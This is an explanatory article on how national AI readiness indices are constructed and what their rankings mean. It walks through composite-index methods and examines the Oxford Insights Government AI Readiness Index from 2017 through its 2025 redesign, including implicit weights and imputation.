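# National AI readiness indices for public services: how they are built and what their rankings mean

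## How a country index is built

An AI readiness index scores and ranks countries on how well prepared they are to use artificial intelligence. Its publisher may be a consultancy, a university or an international organisation. For each country, the publisher gathers a few dozen measures, such as the share of people online, spending on research, or whether the government has published an AI strategy, and combines them into one number. Statisticians call this number a composite index and each measure an indicator. Most publishers sort their indicators into a handful of top-level groups, called pillars, and some split each pillar into dimensions. Typical pillars include innovation, data, infrastructure and human capital.

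Readiness means having the conditions that the publisher thinks a country needs to use AI well. It differs from adoption, which is the actual use of AI by public servants, firms or the population. A country can have fast networks, plenty of engineers and a sound data protection law while its tax office still works from paper forms.

*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a survey by Jonathan Puerta Pereira for the Portulans Institute, traces these indices to a 2017 proposal by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham to track the development of AI with factual measures. The survey compares nine instruments. Seven of them produce an overall score, using 12 to 122 indicators and covering 19 to 193 countries. The best known are the Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, and the AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

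Publishers of AI readiness indices could use an existing method, because composite indices of competitiveness, governance and human development are much older. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote the standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), with the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre. The Commission's *Toolkit* for index builders still offered the manual in December 2025. It has ten steps, which involve six decisions that affect a country's rank: how to define the concept, which indicators to use for it, how to fill gaps in the data, how to put the indicators on one scale, how to weight them and how to average them. Most of the rest is checking and presentation. The OECD acknowledges that building an index depends more on the builder's craftsmanship than on universally accepted rules.

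### Concept, indicators and gaps

The first step is to define what the index measures, because, in the OECD's words, "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured." The OECD contrasts newer policy concepts with gross domestic product (GDP). GDP also adds up unlike things, but economists have spent half a century working out what the total means and why prices are the right weights. Newer policy concepts have no such theory behind them, so an index of them might be "very subjective." One of the OECD's examples is e-business readiness, a fairly close ancestor of AI readiness.

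The definition of what an index measures should determine which indicators it includes. The OECD gives the example of an innovation index that combines research spending, an input, with new products, an output. If the index is meant to measure innovation performance, it should include only outputs. By the same logic, a readiness index should include the conditions that make AI use possible. Adding an indicator of actual AI use would mix readiness with its intended result.

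The choice of indicators depends heavily on what data are available. Few figures on AI itself cover the whole world, so builders use proxies such as broadband subscriptions or years of schooling. Puerta Pereira lists this reliance on broad indicators as a limitation of both of the best-known indices. The treatment of country size also affects rankings, because a raw count of AI research papers favours large countries, while a count per head favours small rich ones.

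The *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration*, from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, ranks civil services rather than AI readiness, but it documents these choices in unusual detail. It sorts its sources into statistics, assessments and opinion, and AI indices draw on all three. Their assessments are often desk-research indicators, for which a researcher looks for a public document, such as an AI strategy, and scores what they find. Perception indicators record the opinions of surveyed executives, experts or citizens. The same table may therefore combine a count of internet users, a judgement about whether a document exists, and a country's reputation among business people.

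A topic can also drop out of an index for lack of suitable data. The School left collaboration between ministries out of its global index because it found no suitable source with worldwide coverage. It had four measures of open budgets but discarded them because several countries that scored well on them had well-documented corruption or kept part of their spending off the books, and readers would have misread the result. The index has no measure of financial management, although this is an important part of public administration.

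A table of 170 or 190 countries almost always has gaps. The builder can drop the countries with missing figures or fill each gap with an estimate, which is called imputation. Suppose a country reports nothing on digital skills and the builder inserts the average of its neighbours. If the figure is missing because the country has a weak statistical office, its skills may well be below that average, which would make the estimate too high. Most imputation methods assume that whether a figure is missing does not depend on its value, and the OECD points out that no statistical test can establish when this assumption is false. It prefers methods that insert several plausible values in turn, because a single estimate makes the data look more certain than they are. A cruder option is to score a gap as zero, which lowers a country's score for not reporting.

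### Putting everything on one scale

Percentages, dollars and years cannot go straight into an average. The usual remedy is min-max normalisation, which rescales each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1 (or 100):

normalised value = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's figure, and min and max are the lowest and highest figures in the table. If a high figure is bad, as with the cost of internet access, the builder reverses the indicator first.

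The OECD manual's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001 and which the manual recomputes for 23 countries. In that table, average schooling ranges from 7.1 years in Singapore and Slovenia to 12 in the United States. Finland, with 10 years, scores (10 − 7.1) / (12 − 7.1), or 0.59. Singapore and Slovenia score 0, which means only that their 7.1 years is the lowest average in the table.

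The formula scales every country's value using only the lowest and highest values in the table, so it is very sensitive to those two. If three countries have values of 10, 20 and 100, the middle one scores (20 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 0.11. If the highest value were 40 instead of 100, the middle country would score (20 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 0.33. Its score would triple even though its own value was still 20. One extremely high value pushes the other scores towards zero, where large real differences shrink to a few hundredths of a point. When values are close together, the formula magnifies small differences. If all the values lie between 95 and 99, a gap of one point takes up a quarter of the scale.

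Index builders can limit the effect of extreme values. The Environmental Sustainability Index trims its indicators before rescaling, setting any value below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th to that percentile. Taking logarithms shrinks the gaps between the highest values. Both methods are defensible, but they produce different scores.

If the minimum and maximum come from the current year's data, a country can improve its own figure and still lose points because the leader improved faster. Fixing both bounds at a base year avoids this, but a country that passes the old maximum then scores above 1.

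### Weights nobody chose

Most composite indices give all their indicators equal weight. The OECD treats this as a judgement, and one that can disguise the lack of any basis for the weights. Some builders ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, but the experts lose track when there are more than about ten or twelve. Others derive weights from correlations in the data, which corrects for overlap between indicators but does not measure how much each one matters.

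Equal weighting also leaves open what is to be equal. Say an index has four pillars, each worth a quarter of the total. One pillar holds two indicators, so each of them carries 12.5% of the score. Another holds ten, and each of those carries 2.5%. An indicator in the small pillar therefore counts five times as much as one in the large pillar. This is its implicit weight, the share of the total that it carries because of where it sits:

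implicit weight = 1 / (number of pillars × number of indicators in the pillar)

If pillars are divided into dimensions and each level is weighted equally, an indicator's weight is one divided by the product of the number of pillars, the number of dimensions in its pillar and the number of indicators in its dimension. An indicator that is alone in its dimension can therefore have a large share of the total, and moving it to a dimension with more indicators would reduce that share even if the data stayed the same. Weighting all indicators equally instead gives a pillar with ten indicators five times the weight of a pillar with two. A builder can give equal weight to pillars or to indicators, but not to both unless every pillar has the same number of indicators.

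Correlation between indicators also changes their real weight in an index. In a 2003 index of e-business readiness, the share of firms using the internet and the share of firms with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two may be aspects of the same thing, which the index then counts twice, or different things that happen to go together. The OECD does not think statistics alone can settle which is true.

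An indicator on which nearly all countries score the same hardly affects the ranking, whatever its official weight. A yes-or-no question about having an AI strategy, for example, affects the ranking less as more governments publish one. In *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators*, the statistician Andrea Saltelli (2011) found important discrepancies in most composite indices between the weights developers declare and the variables' actual influence.

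### Averages and compensation

The last calculation averages the pillar scores, using either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of pillars. The geometric mean is a root of their product, and the number of pillars determines which root. With four pillars, it is the fourth root.

| | Innovation | Data | Infrastructure | Human capital | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
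|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 52 |
| Country B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

In an arithmetic mean, a high score in one pillar fully makes up for a low score in another, a property called compensation. Country A has excellent laboratories, data and networks but almost nobody trained to use them. It leads Country B by 70 to 65 on the arithmetic mean but trails by 52 to 65 on the geometric mean. A's lead on the arithmetic mean is fair if one believes that skilled staff are one asset among several for AI in government, but it is an artefact if one believes that nothing works without them.

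The two means also reward different improvements. Suppose Country A raises its human capital score from 10 to 20. Its arithmetic mean rises by 2.5 points, the same as if it had raised innovation from 90 to 100. Its geometric mean rises from 52 to 62 with the human capital improvement, but by less than 1.5 points with the innovation one. The OECD sees this as an advantage of the geometric mean, because it gives a government that wants to climb the ranking a reason to work on its weakest area. However, a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and min-max normalisation gives a zero to the last country on every indicator, so anyone who combines the two has to shift the scale first.

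With real data, the choice of mean can change a country's rank by many places. In the OECD's table of 23 countries, which uses the same data and equal weights for both means, South Korea ranks 5th by the arithmetic mean and 16th by the geometric mean. Belgium rises from 14th to 9th, and Japan ranks 4th by both.

### How firm a rank is

The index ranks countries by their final scores, but the ranks don't show how far apart those scores are. For example, countries scoring 61.2, 61.0 and 60.9 become 40th, 41st and 42nd, even though the first gap is twice the second.

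Uncertainty analysis measures how much a country's rank depends on the index builder's choices. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed making this part of building any index. The builder first lists the choices that a reasonable person could have made differently. In the OECD's worked example, these are how to fill gaps in the data, how to normalise, whether to leave out one indicator, which weighting scheme to use, which of 20 experts' weights to adopt, and how to aggregate. A computer then picks one option for each choice at random, recalculates the index and records every country's rank. After many such runs, each country has a range of ranks. For example, a country ranked 38th in the published table might range from 31st to 52nd.

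Sensitivity analysis then asks which choice caused the spread. For each choice X it computes

S = V(E(Y | X)) / V(Y)

where Y is a country's rank, V its variance over all the runs, and E(Y | X) its average rank when X is held at one option. An S of 0.6 for the choice of mean would say that settling this one question would, on average, remove 60% of the variance in that country's rank.

Few index publishers do any of this. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, describes what happened when outsiders did something similar. One of his cases is the bank's own ranking of countries by ease of doing business, for which Bjørn Høyland, Kalle Moene and Fredrik Willumsen estimated margins of error. Georgia was ranked 18th, with a 95% interval from 11 to 59. Mauritius was ranked 27th but could have been anywhere from 16th to 77th.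 Ranks at the top and bottom were much more certain, and Singapore and New Zealand were almost surely in the top ten. The three economists concluded that such an index can separate the best from the worst but does poorly with the many countries in between, and that publishers would do better to report a few broad groups.

Two versions of an index can correlate closely and still rank some countries very differently. Close correlation, which index builders often cite in response to doubts of this kind, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Ravallion used a different formula to recalculate the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. His version had a correlation of 0.98 with the official one, but New Zealand fell from 3rd to 18th and Qatar rose from 38th to 3rd.

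### The "mashup" criticism and the reply

Ravallion's larger complaint is about what he calls "mashup" indices, composite indices whose producers are free to choose both the variables and the weights, limited only by what data exist. He counts the Human Development Index as one, along with a *Newsweek* ranking of the "World's Best Countries" whose purpose he could not make out, but not GDP, because theory constrains how it is built. He was writing before the AI indices appeared, but they fit the definition well, since there is no theory for deciding, for example, how many start-ups make up for a missing data protection law.

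An index implies a rate of exchange between its indicators, and Ravallion's argument has most force here. In an arithmetic mean of min-max indicators, one extra unit of an indicator adds its weight divided by its range to the score. If schooling and internet use have equal weights, and countries differ by at most 5 years in the first and 80 percentage points in the second, one more year of schooling is worth 16 percentage points of internet use. Nobody chose that rate, and it will change if a country with less schooling than all the others joins the index.

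Ravallion calculated the equivalent rates for the 2010 Human Development Index. An extra year of life expectancy counted the same as 50 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. This gap arose from the geometric mean, which the United Nations had just adopted to limit compensation. Zimbabwe's income was so low that gains in anything else barely moved its score, and its people would have had to live past 150 for it to catch up with the next country in the table. The geometric mean is therefore not simply fairer than the arithmetic mean. Members of the team behind the index replied that it was never meant as a complete measure of welfare, and that it is a mistake to read values into its trade-offs. Ravallion answered that he was claiming only that the formula contains these rates and that users should be able to see them before accepting the result.

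He also doubts the practical use of the total. A finance ministry deciding whether to fund broadband or teacher training needs the separate indicators, which a publisher could just as well set out side by side as a "dashboard". Ranks also are not adjusted for a country's circumstances. Very poor countries rank near the bottom of almost every development index, even when their governments have done well with what they had.

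People who defend combining indicators into a single number argue mostly that it attracts attention. The OECD quotes the economist Andrew Sharpe, who divides opinion into aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators believe that a single number can capture something real, and that it draws the press, and through the press politicians, to a subject they would otherwise ignore. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, because they see the weights as arbitrary. The OECD does not take a side, but says the purpose of such an index is to start a discussion. Ravallion partly agrees with the aggregators. He does not want mashup indices abandoned, thinks the Human Development Index helped draw attention to health and schooling where policy debates had been too narrow, and notes that averaging several noisy indicators can cancel out some of their errors.

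A total score can lead to good questions when the publisher also shows the component scores. On the Technology Achievement Index, Finland scores 74 and Japan 70, which looks like a near tie. But Finland scores 19 on patents to Japan's 100, and 100 on university enrolment in science and engineering to Japan's 36. A Japanese official can see from the component scores, but not from the total, that Japan trails Finland on enrolment.

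Ravallion observes that rankings make the news, but the variables and weights behind them rarely get the same scrutiny. The Human Development Index kept equal weights on its three components for its first twenty years, though one would expect the weights to change if publishing a number started a debate about what should count. Ravallion would rather have publishers let readers set the weights themselves and see how the ranking changes, as the OECD does on its Better Life Index website.

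## The Government AI Readiness Index from 2017 to 2024

Oxford Insights, which advises governments on AI and digital transformation, published its first Government AI Readiness Index in 2017. Through 2024, the company used the index to answer much the same "exam question": how ready is a given government to use AI in delivering public services to its citizens? The question is about governments, but much of the data used to answer it describes the wider economy. In 2025 the company changed both the question and the index's pillars.

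| Edition | Countries and territories | Indicators | Top-level groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OECD members | 9 | 3 |
| 2019 | 194 | 11 | 4 |
| 2020 | 172 | 33 | 3 |
| 2021 | 160 | 42 | 3 |
| 2022 | 181 | 39 | 3 |
| 2023 | 193 | 39 | 3 |
| 2024 | 188 | 40 | 3 |

### From eleven indicators to three pillars

The second edition, *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019), extended the ranking from OECD members to every country in the United Nations, plus Taiwan. Canada's International Development Research Centre commissioned it. Miller and Stirling sorted 11 indicators into four clusters. The governance cluster recorded whether a country had a data protection law and whether it had a national AI strategy, which could also be "pending". Infrastructure and data covered open data, government purchasing of advanced technology, and a United Nations e-government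 score. Skills and education covered digital skills, private-sector innovation, and the number of AI start-ups, so innovation and human capital were already in the same cluster. Government and public services covered online services, government effectiveness, and the importance of information technology in the government's plans.

These clusters did not affect the scores. Miller and Stirling rescaled each indicator to run from 0 to 1 and added up the results, so the highest possible score was 11. Singapore came first with 9.186. They gave every indicator the same weight because the people they consulted thought them equally important. Online services counted twice because the e-government score already included them, but Miller and Stirling judged that this made no significant difference to the ranking.

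Miller and Stirling also decided not to estimate missing figures, so a gap added nothing to a country's total. China came 20th, though they had expected it to be at or very near the top. They attributed this at least partly to missing data, citing the Open Data Index, which did not cover China. But full marks on open data would have added only one point to China's score of 7.370, enough for 11th place. Either China had other gaps in its data, or the indicators did not measure the strengths that had led Miller and Stirling to expect a higher rank.

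*Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020), the next edition, introduced the three-pillar form, tripled the number of indicators to 33 and sorted them into ten dimensions. The United States took first place and Singapore fell to sixth (Global Government Forum, *USA tops AI readiness index*, 2020). The method had changed along with the data, which statisticians call a break in series, so the fall does not show whether Singapore's government had become less prepared.

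China ranked 19th in 2020. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Index 2020 published* reports that this position was now attributed to the difference between readiness and implementation, rather than to missing data. China was making better use of its capabilities than many countries with higher readiness scores. This explanation implies that a government can be well ahead in using AI and still rank behind eighteen others.

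The framework then stayed fairly stable. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the 2021 index had 42 indicators, still grouped into ten dimensions and three pillars. *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues, 2022) used 39 indicators.

### What the 2023 edition measured

*Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) lists every indicator and its source in its methodology annex. The last column below gives each indicator's implicit weight, in points out of a total of 100.

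| Pillar | Dimension | Indicators | Examples | Points per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Vision | 1 | National AI strategy | 8.33 |
| Government | Governance and Ethics | 5 | Data protection law, cybersecurity, national ethics framework | 1.67 |
| Government | Digital Capacity | 3 | Online services, government IT infrastructure | 2.78 |
| Government | Adaptability | 3 | Government effectiveness, procurement data | 2.78 |
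| Technology Sector | Maturity | 5 | AI unicorns, software spending | 2.22 |
| Technology Sector | Innovation Capacity | 5 | Research spending, venture capital, AI papers | 2.22 |
| Technology Sector | Human Capital | 5 | Science and engineering graduates, GitHub users | 2.22 |
| Data and Infrastructure | Infrastructure | 5 | Broadband quality, 5G, supercomputers | 2.22 |
| Data and Infrastructure | Data Availability | 5 | Open data, households with internet access | 2.22 |
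| Data and Infrastructure | Data Representativeness | 2 | Gender gap in internet access, cost of a device | 5.56 |

(Unicorns are start-ups valued at a billion dollars or more, and GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code.)

Innovation and human capital, two dimensions of the Technology Sector pillar, each make up a ninth of the total score. Infrastructure also makes up a ninth, and data makes up two ninths because it has two dimensions. Human capital here means the skills available to the technology industry, measured by indicators such as the number of engineering graduates or the quality of engineering degrees. No indicator measures whether civil servants can use AI or buy it sensibly, although both abilities seem relevant to the question the index sets out to answer.

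The Technology Sector pillar rests on the assumption that a government depends on its own country's technology industry for AI tools. A small state can buy them abroad, but Hankins and colleagues warn that this may hold back the domestic industry and that a foreign system may have been trained on data that do not fit the country's people. Whether the assumption holds matters for the ranking because the pillar makes up a third of the score. In 2023 the United States came first with 84.80 and Singapore second with 81.97, although Singapore led the world in both of the other pillars. An average of those two pillars alone would put Singapore ahead of the United States by 89.86 to 86.68. Malta scored 80.74 on Government, only slightly less than Germany, but it scored 40.89 on Technology Sector and ranked 33rd, while Germany ranked 8th.

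Several technology indicators, including unicorns, AI research papers and supercomputers, are raw counts rather than per-capita figures. Hankins and colleagues suggest that China, India and Brazil do well on unicorns because they have huge numbers of consumers.

Roughly half of the 39 indicators come from other organisations' indices and rankings, so Oxford Insights inherits their decisions about weighting and missing data as well as the data itself. Some of these indicators measure perceptions, such as regulatory quality, which comes from the Worldwide Governance Indicators and reflects what people think of a government's ability to make sound policy. Some indicators are also categorised a little oddly. Mobile phone subscriptions count as data availability, and "adoption of emerging technologies" counts as infrastructure, though it seems to describe use more than readiness.

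### From raw figures to a total

Oxford Insights put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100 with a variant of min-max normalisation. For nearly all indicators, it set the minimum at zero instead of at the lowest country's figure. The maximum was the highest possible value for data from another index, and usually the highest value any country had reached for other data. A country that scores 60 out of 100 on another index therefore keeps that score, regardless of how other countries perform. Oxford Insights capped two indicators: mobile subscriptions at 130 per 100 people, and the share of women among science and engineering graduates at 50%.

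On eight indicators, a few countries had such high values that they would have scored far above the rest. For these, Oxford Insights took the logarithm of one plus the value before rescaling. Suppose the leading country has 99 AI unicorns and another has 9. The second country would score about 9 out of 100 without the logarithm and 50 with it, because log(10) / log(100) = 0.5.

The rest is averaging. The mean of the indicators gives the dimension, the mean of the dimensions gives the pillar, and the mean of the three pillars gives the total. New Zealand in 2023 scored 51.85 on Government, 47.05 on Technology Sector and 81.66 on Data and Infrastructure:

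(51.85 + 47.05 + 81.66) / 3 = 60.19

New Zealand ranked 49th with a published total of 60.18, which presumably reflects rounding. The index uses arithmetic means throughout, so the country's good networks fully offset its weaker Government score.

Hankins and colleagues write that all indicators, dimensions and pillars had equal weight, but the implicit weights of the indicators ranged from 1.67 to 8.33 points.

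### What a published strategy was worth

The 8.33 belongs to the national AI strategy. It was the only indicator of Vision, which was one of four dimensions in the Government pillar, so its share of the total was

1/3 × 1/4 × 1/1 = 1/12, or 8.33 points out of 100

One infrastructure indicator carried

1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/45, or 2.22 points out of 100

A strategy therefore counted 3.75 times as much as broadband quality, and as much as data protection law, cybersecurity, regulatory quality, accountability and an ethics framework combined. A government without a strategy could gain 8.33 points by publishing one, but a country with no supercomputers on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines would have had to match the country with the most to gain all 2.22 points for supercomputers.

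This difference came from the 2020 redesign. In the 2019 edition, a strategy was worth one point in eleven, or 9.1%, the same as any other indicator. Oxford Insights then added many more indicators, and by 2023 most were worth between 2% and 3%. The strategy indicator was the only one in its dimension, so its weight barely fell.

Its real influence was probably even larger, because scores on a yes-or-no question range from 0 to 100, while countries' scores on many of the other indicators are much closer together. If scores on an indicator worth 2.22 points run from 40 to 90, that indicator can separate two countries by at most 1.1 points.

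New Zealand had no national AI strategy in 2023. If it had had one and nothing else had changed, it would have scored about 68.5 and ranked 25th instead of 49th. Further down the table, where scores are closer, 8.33 points separated 135th place from 97th.

The published Government pillar scores also show what happened when countries produced a strategy or failed to. Full credit for a strategy is worth 25 points in this pillar.

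| Country | State of the strategy | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Published in 2023 | 35.01 | 59.65 | +24.64 |
| Rwanda | Published in 2023 | 53.28 | 67.82 | +14.54 |
| Benin | Published in 2023 | 48.40 | 61.38 | +12.98 |
| Tajikistan | Announced in 2022, published in 2023 | 41.81 | 53.18 | +11.37 |
| Ethiopia | Due for release in 2023 | 25.15 | 37.29 | +12.14 |
| Sri Lanka | Due for release in 2023 | 30.19 | 42.05 | +11.86 |
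| New Zealand | "Forthcoming" in 2022, none in 2023 | 63.23 | 51.85 | −11.38 |

Senegal gained almost exactly the 25 points and climbed from 116th to 91st, while its scores on the other two pillars barely changed. The other changes are close to half that size, which suggests that a forthcoming strategy received half credit. Hankins and colleagues label the indicator yes or no, but they also mention that a few indicators allow only scores of 0, 50 and 100, and "pending" had been a possible answer in 2019. If this reading is right, a government could gain about four points on the total by announcing a strategy and another four by publishing it. New Zealand would have lost its four points because it announced a strategy but didn't publish one. Other indicators also changed between the two editions, so none of these differences isolates the effect of the strategy indicator.

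Giving an AI strategy five times the weight of a data protection law seems hard to justify. Miller and Stirling considered a coherent strategy a good proxy for the strength of AI governance, and a government that has never written down what it wants from AI may well be poorly prepared to use it. These are reasons to include the indicator, and perhaps to count it double.

### Filling the gaps

In 2019, Oxford Insights gave a country no points for a missing figure, but by 2022 it estimated most missing figures. It excluded countries with data for half of the indicators or fewer. For the rest, it filled each gap with the average for countries in the same region and the same World Bank income group. If an indicator's only possible scores were 0, 50 and 100, Oxford Insights rounded the average to the nearest of these.

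Nauru, a Pacific island state with roughly 12,000 people, shows how much a country's rank can depend on how the index treats missing data. In 2019, when missing data were scored as zero, Nauru ranked 185th of 194. In 2022 it had too little data to be ranked. In 2023 it had just enough, and it ranked 79th, ahead of Tunisia, Rwanda, Morocco and Kenya. More than 40% of its data that year were estimates based on the other high-income countries in the Pacific, Australia and New Zealand. Neither rank is a good measure of how ready Nauru's government was to use AI.

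Hankins and colleagues list 26 countries with more than 40% estimated data. Most are small states or countries in conflict, but the list also includes Taiwan, which ranks 19th in the index. Its peer group includes Singapore, South Korea and Japan, so its rank partly reflects theirs.

For 11 countries, Oxford Insights could not fill some gaps with a peer average, so it averaged the remaining indicators. The 11 include the United States and Canada, which are the only countries in the North America group and so have no peer average when both lack a figure. Both rank in the top five, and their scores are based on fewer data points than those of the countries around them, though this probably makes little difference at that end of the table.

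The new entrants also pushed other countries down. Tajikistan published its strategy in 2023, and its total rose from 35.83 to 38.78, but its rank fell from 109th to 111th. Five of the countries above it (Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino, Nauru and Saint Kitts and Nevis) were not in the 2022 table. Without them, Tajikistan would have risen to 106th.

### What desk research sees and misses

In 2023, researchers scored two of the 39 indicators, the AI strategy and the national ethics framework, through desk research. Together these two were worth exactly 10 points. The researchers worked partly from existing lists, such as the OECD's AI Policy Observatory. This method takes little work for 193 countries, and anyone can check the result by looking for the document.

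The yes-or-no indicator for a national AI strategy shows only that a document exists. A strategy with a budget and a responsible minister scores the same as one that has not been used since its launch. The indicator also does not show who did the work. Rwanda and Senegal published their strategies with support from international organisations, including a German development programme and the World Economic Forum. Such support is legitimate, but it makes a strategy weaker evidence of a government's own capacity than its weight in the index implies.

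This kind of desk research also misses governments that act without a strategy. In July 2023 New Zealand issued guidance on generative AI for its public service, and its education ministry published guidelines for teachers. Guidance on how officials should use AI seems at least as relevant to the index's question as a national strategy. Hankins and colleagues welcomed the guidance in their regional commentary, but the strategy indicator could not count it.

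A country's score can also fall while it is still working on a strategy. Ghana's Government pillar score fell by 12.56 points between 2022 and 2023, apparently because the country lost half credit for a strategy that had not yet appeared. A year later, Ghana was among the countries with a formal AI vision, according to the Tashkent Times. If the lost credit explains the drop, the 2023 score counted a delay as a loss of readiness.

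Oxford Insights has been fairly open about such limits. Miller and Stirling described their index as one "specifically quantitative" view of readiness and thought that some of what makes a government ready cannot be counted. They cited Ghana, whose low 2019 score did not reflect Google's decision to open an AI research centre there, and Belarus, which had been setting up technology hubs. To compensate, they asked regional experts for commentary. One of them, Isaac Rutenberg of Strathmore University in Nairobi, wrote that common measures such as patent applications are poorly suited to African conditions, so observers often discount innovation there. Miller and Stirling also worried that a ranking might encourage a global race for AI.

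The limitations in the 2023 annex are mostly about the age of the data. The indicator for a government's responsiveness to change still came from a 2019 World Economic Forum index, because Hankins and colleagues could find no suitable replacement. Where a country had no recent figure, they used an older one, sometimes five or more years old. The index, published in December 2023, a year into the generative AI boom, therefore described some countries partly as they were before the pandemic. Hankins and colleagues also warn that readers cannot always trace a change in score to a particular policy.

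Changes to the indicators also make it harder to compare years. In 2022, Rogerson and colleagues added indicators on open data and data governance, and the world average for Data Availability dropped by 10 points from the year before because the index was measuring something new. They took the drop as a sign that governments need to pay attention to how they manage data, and they may be right that governments need to do so. In 2023, Oxford Insights replaced four indicators, including one on access to the five largest cloud companies, which it replaced with the number of supercomputers in the country. Singapore's Data and Infrastructure score fell from 94.17 to 89.32 that year, and the scores of Australia, Switzerland and New Zealand fell too. The switch to supercomputers is probably part of the reason, since the new indicator doesn't count computing power that a government rents from a cloud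 company.

The method changed little in the 2024 edition, the last of this type. It used 40 indicators in the same three pillars, with equal weights at each level. *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California, Los Angeles site that examines the 2024 dataset, lists some new sources, including the Global Index on Responsible AI, and shows that desk research was also used for the Data Availability dimension. It criticizes the scores for looking more objective than they are, leaving out factors such as public acceptance of AI, and marginalizing countries with incomplete data. The imputation rule reduced that last problem for countries above the threshold, but its drawback was scores like Nauru's. In 2024, seven countries had too little data to be ranked, including Nauru and Monaco, which had ranked 79th and 67th a year earlier.

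## The 2025 redesign of the Government AI Readiness Index

Oxford Insights changed most of its index for the eighth edition, published in December 2025. *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2025) addresses a new question, replaces the three pillars with six, and increases the number of indicators from 40 to 69, grouped into 14 dimensions. It covers 195 countries, seven more than the year before. The December version contained wrong scores and ranks, so Oxford Insights replaced it in January 2026.

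### A broader question

The 2025 index is based on the question "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" The previous question covered only AI in public services.

Iida and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, governments can help people benefit from AI outside public services by encouraging its use in critical sectors and across the wider economy. Second, AI causes more harm as people use it for more consequential purposes, and a question about public services leaves out the government's role in limiting that harm. Third, governments look to the index for recommendations on how to respond to AI as a whole, and the broader question suits that purpose better.

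The third reason has more to do with the index's readers than with readiness. It fits the framework's description as "normative", a set of things governments should think about. Iida and colleagues accept that countries will take different routes, for example that one may pass an AI law while another relies on voluntary guidelines. A broader question is also harder to answer with a number. The pillars describe what a government does and what its economy has, but no pillar's definition includes results for citizens, such as shorter waits or better diagnoses.

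Iida and colleagues connect the pillars in what they call a theory of change. A government uses its policy capacity to set rules and secure infrastructure. These help AI spread through the public sector and the economy, and resilience lets society absorb the effects. If AI readiness works like this, each link needs the others, so excellent computing power cannot replace missing rules. But the total score is an arithmetic average, so a high score on one pillar can fully offset a low score on another.

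### Six pillars

The shares in this table are worked out from the published scores, by a calculation explained below.

| Pillar | What it covers | Share of the total | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A national vision for AI, resources to carry it out, international cooperation | 10% | Australia, Egypt, Serbia, United Kingdom (100) |
| Governance | Principles that protect rights, the government's own practices, regulatory compliance | 15% | Ireland (94.57) |
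| AI Infrastructure | Computing power, technical infrastructure, data | 25% | United States (91.77) |
| Public Sector Adoption | Digital policy that encourages trials of AI, e-government delivery | 15% | Estonia (99.63) |
| Development and Diffusion | Maturity of the AI industry, human capital, spread of AI through the economy | 25% | United States (88.16) |
| Resilience | Social, economic and environmental effects of AI, risks to safety and security | 10% | Denmark (90.01) |

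Data and infrastructure still share a pillar, AI Infrastructure, but their combined weight has fallen from a third of the total score to a quarter. Innovation and human capital are in Development and Diffusion, which replaces the Technology Sector pillar. That old pillar also made up a third of the total. If the three parts of the new pillar count equally, human capital makes up about 8% of the total, down from 11% in 2023. Most subjects from the old Government pillar are now split among Policy Capacity, Governance and Public Sector Adoption, which together make up 40%. The Resilience pillar is largely new.

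The redesign also mixes readiness with adoption. One part of Development and Diffusion measures how people in a country use AI, including take-up by local businesses. The OECD manual warns against combining inputs and outputs, although the new question makes doing so easier to defend, because a government that harnesses AI presumably has some AI in use. The total score is unsuitable for testing whether readiness leads to adoption, because it already includes some adoption.

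The Public Sector Adoption pillar measures less AI adoption than its name implies. Its definition treats a government's "e-government delivery capabilities" as evidence that it can scale up AI, so a country with excellent online tax returns and no AI behind them could score well. Even so, this pillar is the closest to what the index used to measure, and its results differ a lot from the overall ranking. Peru ranks 8th on it and 60th overall. The United Kingdom ranks 3rd overall, but more than 60 countries score higher on Public Sector Adoption, including Albania, which is ahead by 0.02 points.

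### Recovering the weights

The report does not state the weight of each pillar, but the weights cannot be equal, because Switzerland ranks 26th, one place above India, despite averaging 65.4 over the six pillars to India's 69.5.

The weights can be worked out from the pillar scores and totals that the report prints for 16 countries. Weights of 25% each for AI Infrastructure and for Development and Diffusion, 15% each for Governance and for Public Sector Adoption, and 10% each for Policy Capacity and for Resilience reproduce 14 of the 16 totals to within about 0.01. The exceptions are Australia and New Zealand, whose printed totals seem to be left over from the December version.

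With these weights, and the pillars in the order Policy Capacity, AI Infrastructure, Governance, Public Sector Adoption, Development and Diffusion, and Resilience, Switzerland's total is

0.10 × 39.00 + 0.25 × 68.97 + 0.15 × 89.20 + 0.15 × 73.93 + 0.25 × 61.41 + 0.10 × 59.84 = 66.95

and India's is

0.10 × 96.00 + 0.25 × 63.31 + 0.15 × 64.03 + 0.15 × 79.07 + 0.25 × 54.85 + 0.10 × 59.46 = 66.55

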